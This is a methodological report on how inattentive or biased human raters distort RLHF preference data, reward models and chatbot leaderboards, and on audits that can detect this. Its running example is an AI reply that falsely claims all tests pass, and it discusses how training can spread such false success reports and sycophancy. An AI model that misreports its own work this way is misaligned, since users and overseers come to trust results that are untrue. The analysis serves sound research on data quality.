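The raters who skim and rely on the same cues agree with each other slightly more often than the raters who check the output. A developer who selects labels by agreement would therefore have no reason to prefer labels from the raters who checked, and would need a separate test of whether each rater had read the output.

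Even small correlations between raters matter when many of them work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has directly measured it among RLHF annotators.

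Collecting more labels doesn't remove an error that consistently favours one kind of reply, as with the likes on flattering replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show this for raters under stress, and the same arithmetic applies to a misleading cue. If the cue affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the polished reply in those cases, that reply's share of all votes rises by 3 points. If the vote would otherwise have been evenly split, this adds 0.12 to the gap in reward scores.

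### Hide votes and model names

Developers can keep visible votes from influencing a rater by hiding them until the rater has submitted a judgement. In a labelling tool, this requires little more than a change to the screen. Individual labels may become less accurate, as in the example above, because skimming raters lose a cue that was better than their own impression. On a public site, vote counts help readers find good answers, so the developer has to give up some of that benefit or show the counts only after a reader votes.

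Recent experiments on model names used AI judges, so they provide little evidence of how strongly names sway people. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score selections of story constraints, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. At matched quality, the judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels raised Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's from 11.32% to 51.35%. Some of that rise may come from the text itself, because swapping the labels also changed which text was labelled as Claude's.

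Hiding names doesn't remove all of the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight AI judges on the same 200 medical questions with and without model names. Showing the names weakened the judges' preference for their own answers by only 0.094 rank positions. Most of the preference was present when the names were hidden, probably because judges respond to a model's style and formatting. People who often use a chatbot may also recognise its habits.

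Developers should still hide model names in paid comparisons and randomize the order of replies, since both steps take little effort. Rewriting the replies in a uniform style would hide more clues about which model wrote them, but it would also remove differences in clarity and tone that the developer may want raters to judge. Ordinary chatbot users usually know which product they are using, so comparing reactions from users of different products is not a blind comparison.

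### Ask for an answer before showing the AI's

Some labelling tools show an AI's suggested label and ask the rater to confirm or correct it. If the suggestion is wrong, every rater who sees it may repeat the same mistake.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York, choosing from a list of themes. When they worked unaided, 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested were chosen by at least three of the five. When other groups saw the suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% to 38% when the tool highlighted the suggested labels in advance.

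Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds for those without help, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident in their answers. Annotators got about 12% of simple test questions wrong, with no significant difference between groups, so those who followed the AI had not stopped paying attention altogether.

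The labels then made the AI look better than it was. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 when measured against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 to 19. The labels were subjective, so the AI may have been right in some of the disputed cases. But the higher score isn't evidence of that, because the annotators had seen the answers they were supposed to test.

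Raters' errors may not be independent even if the raters see suggestions from different models, because the models may make similar mistakes. GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama, a model from another company (F1 of 0.62), better than they matched the unaided annotators' labels.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found a similar problem in a task with definite answers. They asked 2,784 people to review AI-suggested emissions figures from company reports. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, but selecting only sceptical raters could introduce other biases, particularly in judgements of taste.

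It is safest to have raters record their own answer before they see the AI's, then let them revise it. Keeping both answers lets the developer see how often the suggestion changed a rater's mind. This order gives up the time that pre-filled labels can save on some tasks, though they saved no time for Schroeder and colleagues' annotators. If the developer has to show suggestions first, rejecting one should take no more work than accepting it. A form that requires an explanation only from raters who disagree will discourage disagreement. AI help that points to evidence, such as a test log, gives the rater something to check, which a bare label does not.

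### When annotators ask a chatbot

Annotators can also get an AI's answer from outside the labelling tool. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers doing a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for it. The practice still seems common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-written ones. The most experienced researchers reported this more often, so others may have missed it.

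All these figures concern written answers. The rate for preference comparisons could be lower, because clicking on A or B is already easy, or higher for long technical replies that take effort to judge. Detection is also harder for comparisons, because a click leaves no writing style to examine.

Suppose 30% of raters copy the same chatbot, and the chatbot is as accurate as the other raters. Two randomly chosen raters both copy it 9% of the time, which gives an error correlation of 0.09. Five raters then provide as much information as about 3.7 independent ones, and no number of raters can provide more than about 11 independent ones would. If the chatbot is more accurate than the raters, copying it improves individual labels, but the raters who copy it still share its errors.

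Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues roughly halved crowd workers' chatbot use, from about 30%, by asking them not to use chatbots and by making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). But when the task involves code, disabling copying also stops honest raters from testing a reply in a terminal, so a developer who does this needs to build a terminal or a search tool into the labelling software. Raters can still get around the block by photographing the screen or retyping a short passage.

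Punishing suspected chatbot use can penalize annotators who didn't use one, because the usual signs are unreliable. Among the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers, 63.6% cited unusually fast completion, which could also come from a careless human. About 39% had rejected workers' submissions. Asking annotators to disclose chatbot use, without docking their pay for it, would let the developer set those labels aside, though some annotators will still conceal it.

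### Let raters talk after they vote

Separating raters doesn't make their errors unrelated if they all rely on the same surface cue. Suppose five raters compare the two coding replies from the opening example. Four skim them and choose reply A because of its line "All tests pass." The fifth runs the tests, finds the failure and chooses reply B. A majority vote selects reply A and discards the only judgement based on running the tests.

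Discussion can correct this because raters share their reasons as well as their verdicts. In a cascade, people see what others chose but not how much each of them knew. Once the fifth rater shows the failed test, the other four have good reason to change their votes. But discussion can also spread mistakes, especially if one person is confident or senior. In both the film and board-game studies, people followed their friends' ratings, so members of a close team may copy one another even if they no longer follow the crowd.

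Raters should therefore submit a vote and a short reason before they see anyone else's, then discuss their disagreements and vote again. The first votes show how far they agreed independently. The second votes reflect a shared discussion, so the developer should count them as one group judgement instead of separate labels. Discussing every item would take too much of the raters' time, so the developer can reserve discussion for split votes and a random sample of unanimous ones. Unanimous votes need checking because raters who skimmed may all have missed the same failed test.

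## Measure how closely raters read and check

Developers can't tell from votes, or from agreement among votes, whether anyone read the replies. They have six common ways to look for evidence, ranging from logs, which cost almost nothing, to written explanations, which someone has to read. Raters can pass all six without checking anything, so developers need to know which shortcuts each one fails to catch.

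The survey researcher Jon Krosnick described these shortcuts in 1991. To answer a question well, people have to work out what it means, recall what is relevant, weigh it up and choose an answer. Many people do this less thoroughly, or skip the middle steps, and give an answer that is good enough. Krosnick called this satisficing, a term coined by the economist Herbert Simon. He expected more of it when questions are hard and people have little skill or motivation. Comparing two long technical replies for a fixed fee fits that description. A rater who satisfices may choose the longer reply, or the first one that looks all right.

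| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | How raters pass without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and scroll logs | Votes too fast for reading | Slow but distracted raters | Leave the page open and scroll down |
| Attention checks | Raters who ignore the items | Raters who skim long replies | Look out for short, odd instructions |
| Repeated items | Choices that change | Shortcuts used every time | Always choose the longer reply |
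| Reworded items | Scores that depend on wording | Mistakes that survive rewording | Judge by topic |
| Planted-error items | Failure to find a known mistake | Other kinds of mistake | Guess, or learn what planted mistakes look like |
| Explanations | Raters with nothing specific to say | Reasons invented afterwards | Describe the reply on the screen |

### Reading time and attention checks

It is easier to rule out reading from logs than to confirm it. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for adults, reading two 300-word replies takes two and a half minutes. A rater who votes after ten seconds has had time for about 40 words. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, uses a minimum reading time on its public comparison site to filter out obvious abuse. A minimum time can't do much more than that, because time is a poor guide to how closely a rater engaged. Scroll logs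 help with long replies, because a rater who never reached the last paragraph can't have read it.

An attention check is an instruction placed among the real items. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful AI answer would be. They included three checks, each an instruction to choose a score in a given range, such as 40 to 60. They excluded the eight people who failed at least one. The remaining 100 also rated the clear cases well, giving plainly harmful prompts an average of 92 and plainly harmless ones 6.6.

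Three checks catch raters who ignore most items but often miss those who ignore only some. A rater who skips one item in five, and fails any check they skip, still passes all three 51% of the time. Each check is also just one sentence long, so passing it is weak evidence that a rater reads long replies to the end, and no evidence that they verify the claims in those replies. A rater could pass every check and still choose the coding reply that falsely reports passing tests.

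### Ask the same question twice

Repeated items test whether a rater gives the same answer again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. The datasets were PluriHarms, which contains Li and colleagues' harm scores, and PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies. A pair counted as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

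Both figures include some differences that a careful rater might produce. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was clearly worse than the other. According to the paper's appendix, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought they should, but the 35.7% still counts those cases as inconsistent. Excluding them leaves 134 inconsistent cases, or about 20%.

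The strictest test used exact repeats, where a PRISM rater scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a reply to "Hello" |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
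| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

Political scientists call the first group non-attitudes, meaning answers people give despite having no opinion. Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random between surveys. In the second group, the rater may have had good reasons both times. For example, a neutral reply about a celebrity can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

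The percentages describe these 44 cases, not PRISM as a whole, because Ghafouri and colleagues left out repeats with similar scores. They also assigned the causes themselves and acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. They matched repeats on the prompt, the reply and the model but not on the earlier conversation, which could affect how good a reply to "thank you" seems. Only the four cases of confusion or inattention point clearly to a failure to read. A rater can read a greeting closely and still have no opinion about it, so repeats measure how stable a choice is rather than how closely the rater read.

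Rewording an item tests whether raters respond to its meaning. Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs made equivalent requests in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request. The rewording lowered the average score for that pair from 80 to 65, so it would bias the labels. In a pair about software security, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the changes would add noise without favouring either version.

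Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing raters 5% of items twice adds only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They advise leaving at least 20 items between the two showings and giving each rater 15 to 20 repeats. Rewording items costs more because someone has to write versions with exactly the same meaning. They estimate two to four hours for 1,000 pairs, but that is about ten seconds a pair, which is surely too low.

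### Objections to the consistency results

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency doesn't come only from careless raters, whom a developer could remove. It persisted among people who passed attention checks and scored the clear cases consistently, and it depended on wording and subject. Raters' demographics and psychological traits hardly predicted it. This is good evidence against a few bad raters causing the problem, but it doesn't rule out brief lapses, since three attention checks can't show whether someone was concentrating on the reactor prompts. Because the PluriHarms prompts are only a sentence or two long, unsettled opinions probably account for more of the inconsistency than unread text does.

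Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies don't average out across many raters, because they lean in one direction. For each rater and each theme, such as child harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores on that theme by the variance in random groups of that rater's scores. Raters with lower ratios, whom they treat as more consistent, scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the others did. When they filtered out the inconsistent raters, the majority harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

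That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. In simulated panels of five, labels flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half voted. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine them. Some borderline prompts would also flip by chance with panels that small.

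The ratio is a doubtful measure of carelessness. PluriHarms includes prompts with different levels of danger by design, so a careful rater should give a wide range of scores within a theme. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions children would have a lower ratio and a higher average. This could explain part of the 13-point gap even if no rater was careless.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that statistical models can estimate a separate error rate for each rater, but argue that better statistics wouldn't fully solve the problem because its causes need different remedies. A developer should drop a label from someone with no opinion, but rewrite an item whose wording sways people. They leave two further objections open. Human feedback may become less important as automatic rewards spread, and nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished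 models. They also haven't tested whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model.

### Plant mistakes that only a check will find

A rater who always chooses the longer reply will answer repeated items consistently. A planted-error item can catch that shortcut because the developer knows which reply is wrong. PRISM accidentally contained some of these items, in which the reply only repeated the user's words. Two raters gave such replies scores of 47 and 91, although reading one line would have revealed the fault.

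Deliberate errors can test for deeper engagement. The developer might copy a correct coding reply and change the copy so that its summary contradicts its details. A rater who reads both replies in full can find that mistake. In another pair, the copy might falsely report that a test passed, as reply A does in the opening example. A rater can't find that mistake by reading alone. A rater who finds the contradictions but misses the false test reports is reading without checking.

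The wrong reply should be the more polished one in half of the pairs. If the wrong reply were always more polished, raters could learn to choose the plainer one, and if it never were, raters who follow polish would get every item right. Someone also has to confirm that the supposedly correct reply contains no mistakes. Raters may share the answers, so the developer has to keep writing new items. Even then, the score measures only whether raters catch the kinds of mistake the developer planted. For example, a rater who reliably reruns tests may never open a cited source.

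### Explanations for the wrong choice

Asking raters to explain a choice takes the most work, because they have to write the explanation and someone has to read it. It also seems the most revealing, since a rater who hasn't read the replies should struggle to say why one is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether explanations reflect the choices people made.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave each 20 pairs of AI replies to compare. After choosing, they sometimes had to explain their decision on a new page that showed only the chosen reply. For four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the other reply, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." The page had no A or B label that might have revealed the swap.

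In 91% of the 200 exchanges, participants didn't mention in their explanations that anything was wrong. One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus as a morning star. The page then showed a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other explanations matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, and some were too vague to match either. Explanations written after an unnoticed exchange were about as long as the others and took about as much time to write, so checking logs wouldn't have identified them.

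Wu gives a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of trials in which the exchange went unnoticed. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because each person contributed four trials and the 18 detections came from 11 people. Another nine people described the exchange in a questionnaire afterwards but hadn't objected at the time. Some participants may therefore have suspected something but assumed the website had made a mistake, or decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

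The participants could have read both replies, chosen one for a slight advantage and forgotten which it was, so the experiment doesn't show that they hadn't read them. Wu's method comes from an earlier study by Johansson and colleagues, in which people chose between photographs of two faces and missed 87% of the exchanges. A face takes only a moment to look at, so skimming can hardly explain that result. Some of Wu's participants also gave explanations that matched their original choice, which suggests that they had read and remembered at least part of the reply.

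Missing an exchange is therefore weak evidence that a rater skimmed. Suppose careful readers miss 85% of exchanges and skimming raters miss 95%. If half of all raters skim, a miss raises the chance that a rater skimmed only from 50% to 53%. Noticing an exchange is stronger evidence, since it lowers that chance to 25%. To measure the effect of reading, a researcher could repeat Wu's experiment with an added question about what both replies said, then compare how often raters who answer correctly and incorrectly notice the exchange.

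The experiment shows that people can write a plausible explanation for a choice they didn't make, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how someone decided. An explanation is more useful if it names something the developer can look up, such as a particular test result.

### Low-effort votes on public comparison sites

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site doesn't pay them or require them to read the replies. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting by replacing 10% of the labels in a set of 55,000 votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places in the ranking, one fell five and one didn't move. All three appeared in relatively few votes, so their rankings were easier to change.

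The 10% was an assumption, because nobody knows how many votes on the site are careless. We can't estimate the number from how often voters disagree, because careful raters can also disagree about open-ended questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated students unlimited time to judge replies to such questions, the students' agreement was often close to chance. The researchers think it may be easier to identify careless users than careless votes, by comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's.

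*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of votes can change the top of a ranking. These votes are unusually influential, so removing the same number at random would rarely matter. In MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, Broderick, one of the researchers, says that in some influential votes the user chose the model that had clearly done worse, perhaps because they clicked the wrong button, lost concentration or didn't know which was better.

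Newer evidence suggests that attention didn't get worse during 2024. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on models that never changed. If more people had voted carelessly, the stronger model in each pair would have won closer to half of the decisive votes, but its share stayed flat through August 2024. The share of votes rating both replies as bad rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Higher expectations could explain that rise, but so could closer reading, since people who look harder find more faults. The flat share doesn't show how many votes were careless to begin with, because a constant 10% of careless votes would also keep it flat.

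Attentive voters can also fail to check facts. In 2026, Arena, as the site is now called, had AI agents check more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Models that people preferred were only slightly more likely to be factual. Arena points out that checking facts by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect accuracy. Voters may also care about more than accuracy, since a refusal contains no false claims but doesn't help the user. Surge AI, which sells human labelling and so has an interest in criticising free votes, gives examples in which the wrong reply won. One winning reply stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so a minute of arithmetic would have shown the error. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but planted-error items could. To use them, Arena would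 have to offer some visitors a ready-made pair, because visitors write their own prompts.

### An audit of 100 pairs

A developer can combine repeats and planted errors in a batch of 100 pairs for each rater. Eighty are new, ordinary pairs. Ten repeat pairs from earlier in the batch, at least 20 items later and with left and right reversed. The other ten contain planted errors that a rater can find only by checking. The developer scatters these ten through the batch and keeps the votes on them out of the training data.

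Suppose a rater changes their answer on two of the ten repeats and chooses the correct reply in eight of the ten planted-error pairs. Both results understate how often the rater guessed, because some guesses match the earlier answer or are correct by chance. Random guesses match half the time, so two changes suggest that the rater was guessing on about four repeats. Similarly, if the rater finds the error whenever they check and guesses otherwise, eight correct answers suggest that they checked about six pairs and guessed right on two of the other four.

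| | Result | 95% interval | Implied share | Range for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers on repeats | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | 40% guessed | 11% to 100% |
| Correct on planted errors | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 60% checked | 0% to 89% |

These ranges are too wide for a decision about one person. A rater who guesses on all ten planted-error pairs has a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. If careful raters are right 85% of the time and skimming raters 60%, then with a pass mark of eight, 18% of careful raters would fail and 17% of skimming raters would pass. With 40 pairs from four batches and a pass mark of 30, only 3% of careful raters would fail and 4% of skimming raters would pass.

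The audit is more useful for judging a whole group. If 50 raters get 400 of 500 planted-error pairs right, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. But answers from the same person tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.1, the 500 answers are equivalent to about 263 independent ones, which widens the margin to 4.8 points. Raters then checked an estimated 60% of the pairs, give or take 10 points. Each rater should get different planted errors, or one badly written item could distort everyone's results.

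The developer should read the two scores together. Raters who never change their answers but get only half of the planted-error pairs right are probably using the same shortcut every time, and a consistency filter would keep them. Raters who find nearly every planted error but often change their minds on ordinary pairs probably check well and have no strong preference between similar replies. The developer should keep their votes on factual questions and could let them answer "unsure" on the other pairs.

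## Calculate what careless labels do to a reward model

An audit estimates how many votes come from raters who checked the replies. The other raters' effect on a reward model depends on how they choose. Random clicks weaken the preference the model learns from raters who checked, while votes for the better-looking reply can reverse it.

### Random clicks and votes for polish

In the opening example, the polished reply A falsely says that all tests pass, and the plain reply B names the failing test. Let e be the share of votes from raters who check, and suppose these raters choose B 90% of the time. If everyone else clicks at random, then

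share of votes for B = 0.9e + 0.5(1 − e) = 0.5 + 0.4e

This is above one half whenever e is above zero. B wins even if one rater in a hundred checks, though only just.

Now suppose that everyone else goes by polish and chooses A 70% of the time, which leaves 30% for B:

share of votes for B = 0.9e + 0.3(1 − e) = 0.3 + 0.6e

B now wins only if e is greater than one third. The table converts both vote shares into the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry formula fits to them. A positive gap means B scores higher.

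| Raters who check | B's votes, others click at random | Reward gap | B's votes, others go by polish | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 | 90% | +2.20 |
| 50% | 70% | +0.85 | 60% | +0.41 |
| 33.3% | 63% | +0.55 | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 58% | +0.32 | 42% | −0.32 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 30% | −0.85 |

The 90% and 70% are assumptions, and the threshold depends on them. If the other raters choose A only 60% of the time, 20% of raters must check for B to reach the threshold. If the others choose A 80% of the time, 43% must check.

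Collecting more votes helps if the raters who don't check click at random, and does harm if they go by polish. With 20% of raters checking and the rest clicking at random, B wins a majority of 25 votes 79% of the time, a majority of 101 votes 95% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 votes practically always. If the rest go by polish, these are A's chances of winning.

### From a small gap to a common behaviour

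Even a gap of 0.32 can have a large effect after the final training step. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for an ideally trained model, a reward gap multiplies the odds of one reply against the other by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, a gap of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 25.

A developer whose raters click at random can therefore compensate for the smaller gap by lowering the penalty. If the raters instead judge by polish, lowering the penalty makes the model write false reports more often.

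Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. Suppose one reply in five contains a false success report, and the reward model always scores those replies highest. Best-of-4 then picks a false report 59% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 97% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result that selection makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, so the greatest risk comes from faults the model already has.

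### Wu's experiments with swapped labels

Wu, whose experiment on unnoticed exchanges appears above, also trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human choices, which has 160,800 training pairs. Before training, Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. A random click changes a label only half of the time, so swapping 10% of labels has the same effect as replacing 20% of them with random clicks, and swapping 50% makes the labels pure noise.

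Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred reply in a test pair outscored the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, the model with 86 million parameters lost half its margin when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the model with 2 billion lost half at 32.6%. Swapping 25% of labels moves every vote share halfway to 50%, so a model that fitted the shares exactly would lose at least half its margin by then. The larger model lost less than half at that point. Wu suggests that size explains the difference between the two models, but they also differ in design and training settings.

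Test accuracy fell only slightly with up to 30% of labels swapped. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only with 50% swapped. The calculation above predicts this pattern, because accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and random swaps shrink the gap between the scores without reversing it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random and 72% with three quarters random. On difficult chat comparisons, however, it fell from 68% to 55%, close to guessing.

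A reward model's accuracy can also stay stable while many of its choices change, if the changes cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, Wu's reward model reversed about 11% of the choices it had made when trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of choices must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably also occur between two training runs on the same labels.

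The damaged reward models also relied more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Wu's headline comparison, from 0.16 to 0.39, overstates the rise because 0.39 is a rank correlation and 0.16 is not. Measured the same way as the 0.16, the correlation with 50% swapped was 0.15. A model can't learn to prefer long replies from labels swapped half of the time, so the remaining preference probably came from the underlying language model or the training method.

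Wu then concentrated the swaps on particular pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. In the smaller model, the small-margin swaps reversed 40% of choices and the large-margin swaps 23%, compared with 20% for random swaps at the same rate. Concentrated swaps resemble votes for polish because nearly all labels of one kind are wrong, leaving no correct majority to outweigh them.

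The reason close pairs matter so much is less clear. Wu argues that they provide much of what a reward model learns. But the Bradley-Terry formula alone would predict the opposite, because a swapped label on a clear pair shifts the model more than one on a close pair. Whatever the reason, the result is worrying, since raters who skim are most likely to choose the wrong label when two replies look alike.

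### Rising scores and no improvement

Wu also tested whether the damaged reward models could still pick good replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest among the first n, with n doubling from 1 to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Best-of-n selection raised that score by 0.335 when the same model also did the picking. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and was roughly zero at 50%. Yet every damaged reward model gave its own picks higher scores as n grew.

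Part of this follows from the set-up. A model trained on pure noise can't select good replies, and the highest of 64 scores will be at least as high as the first one whatever the scores measure. The gradual loss at lower swap rates is more informative, because accuracy barely changed over the same range. The judge was also a reward model and tended to favour longer replies, so its scores are only a rough guide to quality. Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning, which could do more damage because it keeps adjusting the language model to the faulty scores. Developers can't treat a rising reward score during training as evidence of better replies.

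### One noisy label against three that agree

An experiment at Meta seems to show that noisy labels do little harm. Nie and colleagues took pairs of replies from conversations with AI characters and had three annotators judge how engaging each reply was. They trained reward models on three versions of the data and tested the models both on pairs where all three annotators agreed and on pairs with one label picked at random.

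| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs | Accuracy on single random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 66.84% | 59.01% |
| Only unanimous pairs | 70.86% | 59.02% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 70.59% | 58.94% |
| One random label per pair | 70.96% | 60.18% |

In one kind of reward model, one random label per pair worked as well as unanimous labels, and the 0.1-point difference between them isn't meaningful by itself. In a second kind, which reads both replies together, unanimous labels were ahead by 0.37 points. The noisier training set was also larger, because the unanimous set left out every pair the labelers disagreed on.

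These results are consistent with Wu's. In both experiments, the reward models stayed accurate despite a moderate amount of noise, and Nie and colleagues didn't report the margin or test best-of-n selection on these models. They also filter out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, which removes some of the easiest cues and leaves noise that is closer to random. Their reward models started from a language model with 70 billion parameters, 35 times the size of Wu's larger one.

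But the unanimous test pairs can't reveal a mistake that all three annotators made. Suppose 20% of raters check and the others judge by polish, so that A gets 58% of votes. Three random raters all choose A 19.5% of the time and all choose B 7.4% of the time, so A wins 72% of unanimous verdicts. Keeping only unanimous pairs would teach the reward model the wrong preference more strongly, and a test set built the same way would give it a higher score for learning that preference. This matters less for engagement, where annotators' tastes are close to what the developer wants to measure. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement, but stricter agreement won't help if the annotators don't check.

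### Correct the loss for flipped labels

Several training methods try to undo label noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The method assumes that every label has the same chance, ε, of pointing the wrong way. It calculates the usual penalty for the recorded label and for its opposite, subtracts ε times the second from (1 − ε) times the first, and divides by 1 − 2ε. For a single pair with many votes, this amounts to

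corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If 20% of raters check and 80% click at random, ε is 0.4, because half of the random clicks go the wrong way. B's observed 58% becomes (0.58 − 0.4)/0.2, or 90%, which is how often the checking raters choose it. The correction also multiplies chance errors by five, so the developer needs 25 times as many votes for the same precision. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the votes are entirely random and contain no information about which answer is preferred.

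The same correction increases the error when people vote for polish. B's observed vote share of 42% becomes (0.42 − 0.4)/0.2, or 10%, and the reward gap in favour of the false report grows from 0.32 to 2.20. For any ε below one half, the formula can restore a weakened preference by moving the vote share further from 50%. The share stays on the same side of 50%, so the correction can't reverse a wrong preference.

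A method could in principle reverse it by estimating a different flip rate for each pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) predict this rate from the length of the replies, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the model being trained prefers one of them. They tested their method on labels flipped according to such features. With 40% of labels flipped, a small model picked the better reply 71% of the time when trained with their method and 48% to 54% of the time when trained with five others. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 79% with their method and 57% to 67% with the others.

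These gains are large, but they depend on the flips following the assumed pattern. The method uses the difference in length between two replies without recording which is longer, so it can learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that they choose the longer reply. Votes for polish are wrong when the worse reply is more polished and right when the better reply is more polished, and these features can't separate the two cases.

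Even with better features, the votes would be ambiguous. B's 42% fits a pair where 90% of careful raters would choose B and 60% of labels are flipped, but it fits equally well if only 10% would choose B and 40% are flipped. The developer can't tell which is true from the votes on this pair. Xu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by fitting the flip rates to the model's own early predictions, and their proof that the estimates converge assumes that those predictions are already accurate. If the model first learns to score polish highly, the method could treat the correct labels as the flipped ones.

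Published robustness tests often don't cover this problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly flipping a fixed share of pairs as the standard protocol. Passing such a test shows only that a method can cope with random clicks.

### Clean the data with another model

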